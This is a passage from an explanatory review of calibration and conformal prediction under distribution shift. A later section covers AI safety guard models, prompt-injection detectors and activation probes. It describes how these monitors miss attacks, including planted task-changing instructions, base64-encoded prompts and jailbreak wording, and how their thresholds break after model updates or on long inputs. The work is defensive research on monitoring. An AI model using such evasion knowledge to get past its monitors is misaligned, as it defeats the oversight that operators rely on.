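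The fitted temperatures did not help. Under grade 3 cloud, networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. For networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, the average was 0.241 without it and 0.251 with it. The networks were already close to calibrated on the clean images, so the temperature had little to correct, and the fit contained no information about cloud.

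Choosing the network with the lowest clean ECE would not have helped either, because the networks' ranking by clean ECE was almost unrelated to their ranking by ECE under grade 3 cloud (rank correlation 0.07). Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that keeps a range of plausible functions instead of one, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud. But it tripled the ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108, so it is only attractive if bad conditions are common.

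The study used synthetic clouds and never retrained the networks themselves, so real clouds or full retraining might give different numbers. Still, the pattern appeared with all three kinds of degradation, so it is unlikely to come from how the researchers drew the clouds.

### Undamaged images of unfamiliar kinds

Cases can also become harder without any visible damage. A classifier that sorts pictures into vehicles and animals may be trained with cars and aeroplanes as its vehicles and then applied to ships. The label "vehicle" is still right, but the ships are unlike the training examples.

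In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks on some subtypes of each broad category and tested them on others. On three of their four groups of data sets, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points on the unseen subtypes. On the fourth, a collection of wildlife photographs called iNaturalist, training covered thousands of species and accuracy fell by only 7 to 13 points. Across all the tests, average confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. For example, a ResNet-50 network had 91.0% accuracy and 93.4% confidence on seen subtypes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but 60.7% accuracy and 82.3% confidence on unseen ones. Its ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.217.

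To test whether any loss of accuracy has this effect, Su and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, at five levels of severity, to images of the seen subtypes. For each kind, they worked out the severity that would reduce accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did. At equal accuracy loss, corruption reduced confidence by 17.3 points on average, and unseen subtypes reduced it by 9.9. Corruption also left the network overconfident, but less than unseen subtypes did. The comparison is weakest for iNaturalist, where unseen subtypes reduced accuracy only slightly and only three of the 15 corruptions were mild enough to match.

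Temperature scaling helped here, unlike in the satellite test, because some of the networks were already overconfident on the seen subtypes. It cut ResNet-50's ECE on unseen subtypes by 18% to 57%, depending on the data set. But on the ImageNet task, the ECE after scaling was 0.178 on unseen subtypes, compared with 0.014 on seen ones. A method with separate parameters for each category did worse than a single temperature on three of the four data sets, probably because it fitted the seen subtypes too closely.

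A temperature fitted on the unseen subtypes themselves closed most of the gap. But the shift also worsened the ranking of predictions by confidence. On most data sets, the chance that a correct prediction had higher confidence than a wrong one fell by 0.15 to 0.18. Changing the temperature can't repair this, because dividing the logits by a constant usually preserves most of the ranking and, with two classes, all of it.

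Predictions became most overconfident for categories with few seen subtypes, while those for dogs, which had 117 seen subtypes, stayed fairly well calibrated. In a controlled test, Su and colleagues kept the number of training images fixed and raised the number of seen subtypes per category from one to four. The gap in ECE between unseen and seen subtypes fell from 31 points to 23, so most of it remained.

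### When a single temperature is enough

The noisy version of the harm classifier needs only a new temperature. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives a similar result for graph neural networks. These models classify the nodes of a network, such as the users of a social platform, by combining each node's features with its neighbours'.

The derivation assumes two equally common classes, a linear classifier and scores that are roughly normal in each class. If the stated log odds are t, the true log odds are κt, for one constant κ. When κ is below 1 the classifier is overconfident, when it is above 1 the classifier is underconfident, and in both cases a temperature of 1/κ is the exact repair. For a classifier calibrated on old data,

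$$\kappa = \frac{(2h' - 1)\,\bigl(1 + 4h(1-h)\rho\bigr)}{(2h - 1)\,\bigl(1 + 4h'(1-h')\rho\bigr)}$$

Here h and h′ are the shares of links that connect nodes of the same class in the old and new graphs, and ρ measures how well the features separate the classes. If ρ = 1, h = 0.8 and h′ = 0.65, then κ is 0.43, and the true probability is 0.70 when the stated one is 0.88. If h′ is 0.9, κ is 1.6 and the true probability is 0.96. Extra noise in the features always lowers κ, so it can only cause overconfidence.

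Bahi also added noise to the features of five real graphs with two to 18 classes each. The table gives the ECE without calibration, with a temperature fitted on the old data, and with a temperature fitted using labels from the noisy data.

| Graph | No calibration | Old temperature | New temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
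| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

One new temperature repaired calibration on all five graphs, including those with many classes, which supports the theory. The old temperature was still better than no calibration on four of the five, so Bahi's claim that calibrators fitted on old data fail under shift is too strong for these results. On the exception, roman-empire, the classifier was underconfident before the noise. The old temperature probably made its probabilities more extreme, and the noise then made it overconfident.

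Finding the new temperature without labels was much harder. Bahi's method estimates the accuracy on the new data, then picks the temperature that makes the average confidence match that estimate. On amazon-ratings, it estimated 81% accuracy when the true accuracy was 38%, and the ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.432.

The theory also requires the shift to affect all cases in the same way. That is reasonable when noise affects every input, but not when harm becomes milder in one class, which changes both the slope and the intercept of the correct log odds.

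### Coverage as images get worse

A fixed conformal threshold has the same weakness as a fixed temperature. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) set thresholds on half of ImageNet's validation photographs and applied them to altered versions of the test images. The table gives coverage for a 90% target, with one minus the probability as the nonconformity score. ResNet-50 is a fairly small network, and ViT-B is larger and more accurate.

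| Corruption | Network | Grade 1 | Grade 3 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ResNet-50 | 87.1% | 84.0% | 75.6% |
| Motion blur | ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 24.5% |
| Motion blur | ViT-B | 85.2% | 74.7% | 54.2% |
| Contrast | ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 62.7% | 7.3% |
| Contrast | ViT-B | 85.3% | 80.1% | 28.0% |

Coverage fell below the 90% target in every row, even at the mildest grade. The contrast figures for ResNet-50 are close to those in *Predicted Class Correction*. The more accurate network lost coverage more slowly, and Kasa and Taylor found the same relation between accuracy and coverage across their other tests.

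A cumulative score, like the one in the virtual-screening study, can keep coverage high, but the prediction sets can become very large. With this score, the DeiT-B network covered 98.4% of the images with altered contrast, averaged over the five grades, but its sets contained an average of 216 of the 1,000 possible labels. Few people could act on a list that long, though the sets grew when the images got harder, which is useful as a warning.

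Mehrtens and colleagues also saw coverage fall below the target on tissue slides from a shifted source, and they recommend collecting a new calibration set for each setting.

### Good average coverage with uncovered classes

Marginal coverage can look almost acceptable after a shift while some classes get no coverage. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) audited three model families, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with written class names and so need no training on the particular classes. They set the thresholds on ImageNet photographs, using the cumulative score and a 90% coverage target, and then tested them on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings for each of 1,000 classes.

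Marginal coverage on the drawings was 86% for all three families, but coverage was below 70% for 10% to 12% of the classes and zero for the worst ones. With 50 drawings per class, chance would leave almost no class below 70% if the true coverage of each were 90%. Sharma and Dutta also report that 41% to 44% of classes were below 90%, but this is much weaker evidence, because about 38% would fall below 90% by chance even if the true coverage of each were exactly 90%.

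Some of the unevenness across classes was present without the drawings. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a single threshold left the worst class with about 20% coverage. On a set of car photographs with no shift, CLIP's prediction sets covered 90% of images overall but only 18% of those in the worst class. Some classes are harder than others, and the guarantee permits this because it applies only to average coverage over all images.

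The shift changed which classes were hard. For CLIP, a class's coverage on drawings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the model's accuracy on drawings of that class, but only 0.14 with its accuracy on photographs. A team with only labelled photographs would therefore have had little idea which classes would have low coverage on drawings.

Class-wise thresholds set on photographs raised coverage of the worst class from about 20% to 52–55% on new photographs, but left it at zero on drawings. For CLIP, the average set grew from 26.7 labels to 45.3, with almost no gain in marginal coverage. The thresholds that each class needed on drawings had a rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.20 with those from photographs.

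The small number of calibration photographs per class could explain part of the failure, but pooling similar classes to get more data per threshold didn't help. Raising the coverage target to 99.9% didn't help either. The prediction sets then contained 453 of the 1,000 labels on average and still covered only 31% of the worst class. Larger models were more accurate on the drawings but left about the same share of classes below 70% coverage. Setting thresholds on labelled drawings worked better, raising coverage of the worst class to 75% for CLIP.

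The direction of the shift mattered too. CLIP's coverage was 86% when it was calibrated on photographs and tested on drawings, but 93% when it was calibrated on drawings and tested on photographs. Calibrating on harder cases therefore gave a margin of safety on easier ones, as it would for the harm classifier if its calibration data contained only mild harm. This result holds for marginal coverage on these data sets, and nobody can be sure in advance that a calibration set is harder in every relevant way.

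The same pattern appears in skin images. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, tested prediction sets from a medical model calibrated on one image collection and used on another. The method could withhold a set for unfamiliar images, and gave more weight to calibration images similar to the new one when adjusting its threshold. Among the images it accepted, coverage was 96.4% overall but 77.0% for actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin condition. In one such case, the model ranked an ordinary mole as most likely, and the prediction set left out the correct diagnosis.

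Akhtar and Tanveer's repair gives looser thresholds to classes that had low coverage in validation data from the original collection. Coverage of actinic keratosis rose to 97.0%. This worked even though Sharma and Dutta could not predict the failing classes from old data, because skin collections have only a handful of conditions. The repair can therefore protect several of them, and it automatically protects any class with too few validation images. With 1,000 classes, both measures would require very large prediction sets. The repair's formal guarantee covers only cases exchangeable with the accepted calibration cases, so it does not guarantee the success observed on the second collection.

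### A calibration error that fell for the wrong reason

A shift can also make a reliability measure improve while the system gets worse. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues tested two terrain-recognition models for a search-and-rescue robot, using images from a simulated disaster site and photographs of a physical version of the same site.

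One of the models, a version of the YOLO image-recognition system, labels individual pixels and leaves a pixel unlabelled if no class scores high enough. From simulation to reality, the share of pixels it labelled fell from 6.0% to 1.0%, so it gave the robot no information about the other 99%. On the pixels it did label, its ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.035 and its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 98.5%.

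The harm classifier can produce the same illusion. Suppose harm has become milder, so the classifier's ECE over all items is 0.16, and a team checks only items with z of at least 3. These make up about 1.2% of all items and have an ECE of only about 0.045. That low ECE is misleading because the check leaves out 98% of the harmful items.

Temperature scaling made the robot's model much worse calibrated on real images. The model was badly overconfident on simulated data, so the fitted temperature was very high, at about 19. On real images, where the model was already right on 98.5% of pixels, this temperature pushed confidence far below accuracy and raised the ECE from 0.035 to 0.642. Platt scaling and isotonic regression also raised it, to about 0.25.

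Calibration from simulation sometimes transfers to reality, as it did for the second model, which gives a terrain label to every image patch. The model was about equally overconfident in both settings, with an ECE of 0.385 in simulation and 0.403 in reality, so corrections fitted on simulated patches still worked. Temperature scaling cut the real ECE to 0.067, isotonic regression to 0.071 and Platt scaling to 0.073.

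Split conformal prediction gave this second model 100% coverage on real images at every target tested, but only because each set contained all five labels. The model put nearly all its probability on one class for most patches, even when that class was wrong. As a result, 87% of the calibration scores were almost equal to the maximum, and so was the threshold. This happened on simulated images too, so the shift didn't cause it.

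## How reliable are the confidence scores of AI safety classifiers in new conditions?

Companies that offer language models run classifiers over the prompts, answers and documents the models read, and they block or review whatever scores too high. The traffic changes after calibration because users switch languages, attackers change their wording and developers update the model that the classifier monitors. Studies from 2026 found that a simple correction can repair the scores for more data of the kind it was fitted on. On other kinds of data, it may improve the scores or make them worse.

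### What the classifiers score

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Its score is usually the probability it gives to the word "unsafe". A prompt-injection detector looks for instructions planted in text that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert the system from its task. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a prompt. The model computes those numbers anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation.

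Operators compare the classifier's score with a threshold to decide whether to block, review or pass an item. Some keep a threshold of 0.5. Others use the score that only 1% of a sample of harmless items exceed, which is nearly the same as a class-wise conformal threshold for the harmless class with a 99% coverage target.

For the invented harm classifier, the 1% rule gives a threshold at z = 2.33, which catches 37% of harmful items. Suppose an update to the system adds 0.5 to every score. The classifier now flags 3.4% of benign items, and its Platt probabilities are wrong because the intercept no longer fits. A test of ranking alone would miss both problems, because the AUROC is still 92%.

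### One temperature per model

General-purpose language models are badly overconfident when they act as moderators. Hu pooled seven benchmarks, which range from toxic chat and moral judgements to harmless prompts that sound dangerous. About half of the items are harmful. The six models chose whether to flag each item (option A) or leave it alone (option B).

Hu then fitted one temperature per model on a random half of the items, measured the ECE on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits:

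| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

A temperature of 9 reduces a logit difference of 9 to 1, which lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.73. The correction cut expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision.

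Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it can't correct a model's bias towards one answer. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items, and its ECE before scaling was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. Platt scaling also fits an intercept, so it would change some of this model's decisions, probably for the better.

Hu concludes that fitting one temperature on a held-out validation set can give calibrated thresholds for a deployment. This is true if the validation set resembles the deployment's traffic. In the experiment, both halves of the data came from the same seven benchmarks, in similar proportions and with balanced classes. Real traffic with far fewer harmful items would also need the odds correction.

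Calibration also varied a lot across the seven benchmarks. Before scaling, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.039 on Aegis and 0.446 on BeaverTails, so one temperature is unlikely to suit both.

When Hu swapped the letters assigned to "flag" and "do not flag", the share of harmful items that OLMo-2-7B missed in the moral-judgement benchmark fell from 80% to 2%, while the share of benign items it flagged rose from 3% to 73%. The content was identical, so the model must have a strong bias toward one letter. A calibration fitted with one prompt template may not work with another.

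Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. The stated scores were better calibrated than the logits for all six models, with a lower ECE, but the logits were better at ranking answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The logits are therefore the better choice for a team that uses confidence to select items for human review.

### The same guard on different data sets

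Dedicated guard models are better calibrated on average. On benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, the four that Hu tested had an average ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. But the average conceals large differences between data sets, as Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, found when they tested 13 guards on seven data sets. The table shows five of them:

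| Guard | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.019 | 0.160 | 0.088 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.025 | 0.266 | 0.095 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.021 | 0.238 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.032 | 0.269 | 0.138 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.033 | 0.654 | 0.258 |

All five classifiers did best on XSTest-Response, a collection of model responses, but their worst results were spread across three other data sets. Granite Guardian's 0.654 comes from harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. It wrongly flagged 72% of these prompts. An operator who had checked its calibration only on XSTest-Response would have missed this problem.

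LLaDA-Guard, built by Lek and colleagues, had the lowest average. Unlike the others, it estimates how probable a text's words would be if the text were unsafe and how probable they would be if it were safe. Its score is the difference between the logarithms of these two likelihoods, which is the first term in Bayes' rule for the log odds. The guard leaves out the second term because it assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. An operator who knows the real share of unsafe items could add that term, but the guard's estimates of the two likelihoods may still be poor.

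Lek and colleagues describe the calibration advantage as stable across the individual benchmarks. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven data sets, though it avoided very bad results on more of them. Lek and colleagues also tested the same network with the ordinary method of predicting the label directly, but they compared only accuracy, not calibration, so the improvement in ECE could come partly from the underlying network or its training data.

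### Confident misses that ECE cannot register

Attacks are usually rare, and ECE averages over all inputs. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied what this means for three published prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2, and two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 with 86 million and 22 million parameters. For each detector, Biswas set the threshold so that 1% of a set of ordinary harmless prompts exceeded it, then left it unchanged for every other test. The table gives the share of attacks each detector missed, followed by the share of harmless inputs it flagged:

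| Test inputs | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts, used to set the threshold | 55%, 1% | 53%, 1% | 84%, 1% |
| Documents with harmful content inserted | 65%, 40% | 22%, 15% | 90%, 3% |
| Documents with task-changing instructions | 69%, 40% | 69%, 15% | 97%, 3% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 14%, 1% | 1%, 17% | 8%, 20% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | none, 46% | none, 19% | none, 13% |

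The 1% false-alarm rate did not hold on new inputs, rising to 40% for ProtectAI-v2 on ordinary documents. All three detectors also missed more than half of the attacks on the data used to set the threshold, so the shift was not the only problem. On documents with task-changing instructions, ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Neither a new threshold nor an increasing calibration curve can raise the AUROC.

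Biswas's main argument is a proposition about ECE. Suppose that N inputs include m attacks that the detector misses, and that each of these gets a score of at most e, a number close to zero. On these attacks, the detector's stated probability that the input is harmless is at least 1 − e. Now consider what the misses add to the ECE. If a score bin with n_b inputs contains m_b of them, they raise the bin's observed share of attacks by m_b/n_b. ECE weights each bin by n_b/N, so the total contribution is at most

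$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\cdot\frac{m_b}{n_b} = \frac{m}{N}$$

For example, a detector might process 10,000 inputs, 100 of them attacks, and miss 60 attacks with a score of 0.001 each. These misses add at most 0.006 to its ECE. Among a million inputs, the same 60 misses would add at most 0.00006. In both cases the detector assigned each missed attack a 99.9% probability of being harmless. A low ECE therefore doesn't limit how many attacks a detector can miss.

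On documents with harmful content inserted, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062 over all inputs, which Biswas says would pass a standard calibration audit. On the attacks alone, its average score was 0.093, which is 0.907 below 1.

The first number is much less reassuring than it looks, because a detector that always answered 0 would score almost as well. The test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so that detector would have an ECE of 60/838, or 0.072, and Prompt-Guard-2 did only slightly better. On the task-changing instructions, where attacks made up 16% of the inputs, both versions had an ECE of 0.159, almost exactly the same as always answering 0.

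The second number also needs careful reading, because a perfectly calibrated classifier can have a large error on attacks alone. If the invented harm classifier runs on traffic that is 1% harmful and the team has corrected the intercept, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. Harmful items still get an average probability of only 0.16, because most of them have scores at which benign items are far more common, so the error on harmful items alone is 0.84. The attack-only error measures how little the detector's probabilities respond to attacks, which matters to an operator but isn't by itself evidence of miscalibration.

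Biswas also reports the average of one minus the score over the missed attacks and calls it "severity", a third sense of that word. It stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and shift, mostly because the thresholds were so low. They ranged from 0.004 to 0.028, so every missed attack scored below 0.028 and the average had to be at least 0.972. The miss rates and false-alarm rates in the table are better evidence of how the detectors behave in new conditions.

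### A Platt curve on new prompts

A classifier's scores can rank prompts wrongly, give inaccurate probabilities or be judged against an unsuitable threshold, and few studies separate these failures. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, separated them for a probe that uses a language model's attention values to estimate the probability that a prompt is harmful. They trained the probe on BeaverTails prompts, fitted a Platt curve on held-out prompts from the same source, and applied the same curve to altered or unfamiliar prompts. In each altered set, they transformed harmful and harmless prompts alike so that the alteration could not reveal the label.

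The last column is the recalibration slope, found by fitting a new logistic curve to the corrected log odds. The slope should be 1. A lower slope means the probabilities are too extreme, and a higher one means they are too cautious.

| Test prompts | AUROC | ECE, raw score | ECE, Platt curve from home data | Slope after Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home data | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 1.02 |
| Translated and returned to English | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.171 | 1.49 |
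| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.065 | 0.63 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.146 | 0.99 |
| Translated into Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.138 | 0.85 |
| Encoded in base64 | 0.507 | 0.708 | 0.283 | 0.03 |

Platt scaling worked as intended on the home data, but it quadrupled the raw scores' ECE on the round-trip translated prompts (second row). This is surprising because translation barely changed the prompts, the classifier ranked them as well as it ranked the home data, and the raw scores were already well calibrated.

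The slopes help to explain this. On the home data the raw score was too extreme, with a slope of 0.54, so the Platt curve roughly halved the log odds. On the round-trip prompts the score was less extreme, with a slope of 0.76, so halving went too far. If the true log odds are linear in the raw log odds, a wrong slope alone can't produce a gap of more than about 0.09 at any score, so the intercept must have been wrong as well. That could happen if the class proportions in the two sets differed.

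WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarially worded prompts, had the opposite pattern. After Platt scaling, the slope was almost exactly right but the ECE was still 0.146, so most of the remaining error was probably in the intercept, as it would be after label shift. Luo and colleagues tested for label shift by weighting the examples so that both classes counted equally in every data set, which lowered the raw score's ECE on WildJailbreak from 0.366 to 0.149. With the same weighting, the best threshold from the home data was also nearly the best on WildJailbreak, with an F1 of 0.790 against 0.796 for the ideal threshold. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged.

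This did not work for every score. Luo and colleagues tested two others in the same way. With the home threshold, these scores gave F1 values of 0.42 and 0.59, while the best threshold for each would have given about 0.73. Their distributions within the classes must have shifted.

The base64 row shows that ECE can fall sharply even when the probabilities remain useless. Base64 encoding, which writes text as a string of letters and digits, destroyed the probe's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Platt scaling still cut ECE from 0.708 to 0.283 by making the probabilities less extreme.

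Luo and colleagues also set the threshold using only harmless prompts. With 500 of these prompts and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts from the original source but only 0.2% of those from WildJailbreak. Harmless prompts scored lower on WildJailbreak, so the original threshold was too high there. The probe caught just 3% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, while a threshold reset to allow 1% false alarms would have caught 25%.

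### Scores with no middle

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which can leave almost no intermediate scores for a threshold to separate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a three-billion-parameter guard of this type that judges text and images. It gave 99.8% of items a score of practically 0 or 1. When Na limited the false alarm rate to 1%, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches.

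Suppose a safety classifier gives a score of 1 to 80% of harmful items and 8% of benign ones, and 0 to the rest. A threshold can flag either all the items that score 1 or none of them. To reach a 1% false-alarm rate, the operator would have to flag one in eight of those items at random, which would catch only 10% of harmful items. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling can't help, because both give equal scores equal probabilities.

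Na's results suggest that running the guard several times and using the share of "harmful" verdicts as a smoother score would add little. Two reasoning runs on the same item disagreed in only 2.5% of cases for text and 7.8% for images, so most items would still score 0 or 1.

As an alternative, Na built a guard that computes its score in one pass, without writing any reasoning. Its ECE was 0.043, and one fitted temperature reduced this to 0.015. Its error rate was 17.2% on all cases and 5.5% on the half where it was most confident. It was also about 150 times faster. Na compared it with only one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks, so other reasoning guards may keep more of the middle range. The calibration test did not involve a deliberate shift, and other guards' ECE varied tenfold between data sets in other experiments, so the 0.015 may not hold elsewhere.

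### Predicting when a guard is wrong

Many operators can't check a guard's decisions on real traffic because privacy rules forbid people to read it. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried to get around this in *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft study, by using a second model to estimate the probability that the guard's decision is correct. They used 13 public data sets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text. They trained the second model on 12 data sets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this until they had left out each data set once.

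Across three guards and five kinds of second model, the ECE averaged over the unseen data sets ranged from 0.206 to 0.354. Treating every decision as certainly correct gives an ECE equal to the guard's error rate, which was between 0.31 and 0.42. All the second models improved on that, but it is a weak baseline. Giving every decision the guard's average accuracy on the 12 familiar data sets would have been harder to beat.

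An ECE of 0.2 means the average stated probability could differ from the guard's true accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against using these probabilities to estimate how accurate a guard is in production. They fitted temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the familiar data sets but published results only for the raw probabilities, so the study doesn't show whether those corrections work on new data.

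The ranking held up better. The best second model, a fine-tuned Phi-4 language model, gave correct decisions a higher score than wrong ones 73% to 78% of the time, depending on the guard. If an operator accepted decisions from the highest-ranked down and stopped when 10% of the accepted ones were wrong, they would keep 24% to 36% of all decisions with the best rankings. But Faulkner and colleagues used the correct labels to find the stopping point, so an operator without labels would know which decisions to trust most but not where to stop.

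Given ten examples, GPT-5.4 spotted errors better than any of these models. For the weakest guard, it correctly judged whether a decision was right or wrong 84% of the time, compared with 58% for trusting every decision. However, the interface returned only a verdict, with no probability to calibrate.

### Thresholds in production

The scores also change when inputs get longer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers at Google found that existing activation probes failed to carry over to several conditions that matter in production, and that the move from short to long inputs was especially difficult. They designed new kinds of probe for long inputs, and their findings informed the probes that now guard against misuse of Gemini, Google's language model.

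Input length can matter so much because a probe typically scores each token, a word or piece of a word, and then combines the scores. Suppose it flags an input if any token exceeds the threshold, and each harmless token does so with a probability of 1 in 100,000, independently of the others. It will then flag about 1% of harmless inputs with 1,000 tokens and about 63% of those with 100,000. Averaging the scores instead makes the probe more likely to miss harmful content in long inputs, because 100 harmful tokens hardly affect the average of 100,000. In both cases, a threshold fitted on short inputs is wrong for long ones, even if the probe scores each token exactly as before.

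A default threshold can also produce a large number of false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports a simulation in which 1% of the outputs from an AI agent's tools contained an attack, and a slower second check examined everything the probe flagged. With a threshold of 0.5, a probe trained on standard data flagged a median of 315,000 out of every million outputs. At most 10,000 of those could be attacks, so at least 305,000 were false alarms. At one second per output, the second check would take about 88 hours. Training the probe with added harmless examples that closely resemble attacks cut the number flagged to 74,000, or about 21 hours of checking. Both probes still flagged far more than the 1% of outputs that contained attacks, as expected from a threshold set without regard to how rare attacks are.

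Updating the language model can change a probe's scores even when the traffic stays the same, because the probe reads the model's internal numbers, which the update changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary released updates changed the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while the AUROC hardly moved, much as in the harm classifier when every score rises by 0.5. A rule based on AUROC missed most of the failures. Measuring the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of the damaging updates, and resetting the threshold on such prompts brought the rate back to its target. Resetting it from live traffic was less safe because the estimates were biased or sensitive to changes in how common attacks are, and attackers can send inputs designed to distort them.

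## Can reweighting old data restore the guarantees?

New labels from deployment are often slow or expensive to collect, so researchers have tried reweighting the old ones. If private messages are more common in deployment than in the calibration data, a team can give the labelled private messages more weight when it fits the threshold or the Platt curve. This works if the weights are accurate and the probability of each label for a given input hasn't changed. Both conditions are hard to meet for a safety classifier.

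### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by its density ratio w(x), which is how much more common its input is in deployment than in the calibration data. In ordinary split conformal prediction, the n calibration cases and the new case all count equally. In the weighted version, calibration case i counts for a share

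$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}$$

of the total, and the new case x counts for the remaining share, w(x) divided by the same sum. The score of the new case's true label is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely high. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α.

Suppose a moderation team has 40 labelled items, of which 32 are forum posts and 8 are private messages, and half of the deployment items are messages. Each post then has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each message a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the 40 items have a total weight of 40. The four highest nonconformity scores are:

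| Score of true label | Kind of item | Weight | Total weight at or below this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | message | 2.5 | 40 |
| 0.80 | message | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | post | 0.625 | 35 |
| 0.70 | message | 2.5 | 34.4 |

For a 90% target, the ordinary threshold is the 37th smallest score, 0.70. With weights, a new post brings the total weight to 40.625, and 90% of that is 36.6, so the threshold is 0.80. A new message brings the total to 42.5, and 90% of that is 38.25, so the threshold is 0.90. If the team had half as many calibration items in the same proportions, their total weight would be 20, less than the 20.25 required for a new message. The threshold would then be infinite, and the prediction set would contain every label.

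The proof changes one step of the rank argument. If we see all n + 1 cases without knowing which one is new, each is equally likely to be the new one under exchangeability. Under covariate shift, the probability is proportional to the case's weight, so a message is four times as likely as a post to be the new one. Coverage is at least 1 − α for any number of calibration cases if the weights are exact up to a constant factor, which cancels. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method for label shift works the same way, with weights that depend on the label instead of the input.

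In practice, the exact density ratio is unknown. A common way to estimate it is to train a second classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability q of coming from deployment, the odds q/(1 − q) estimate the density ratio up to a constant factor. Training the classifier requires deployment inputs but not their labels.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. The task was to predict a number, so the method produced intervals instead of sets of labels. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test cases according to two of the variables. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of the unshifted cases and 82.2% of the shifted ones. Weighting raised coverage of the shifted cases to 90.8%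 with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

This test was favourable because it had only five variables, the resampling left the relation between inputs and outcomes unchanged, and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Even so, a random forest, which is a more flexible estimator, sometimes gave a case a probability of exactly 1 of coming from the shifted data. That makes the case's weight infinite, so the researchers had to limit the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

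### Reweighting a Platt curve

Importance-weighted recalibration applies the same weights to the log loss:

$$L(a,b) = -\sum_i w(X_i)\Bigl[t_i\ln p_i + (1-t_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Bigr]$$

Minimizing the weighted loss makes the average fitted probability match the share of positive cases in the reweighted data. In the earlier example, 30% of the posts and 70% of the messages with z = 1 are harmful. Messages grow from half to three quarters of the items at that score, so each post counts as half an item and each message as one and a half. This raises the harmful share from 50% to the correct 60%.

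A Platt curve that is the wrong shape can't fit every score well, but reweighting makes it fit best at the scores that are common in deployment.

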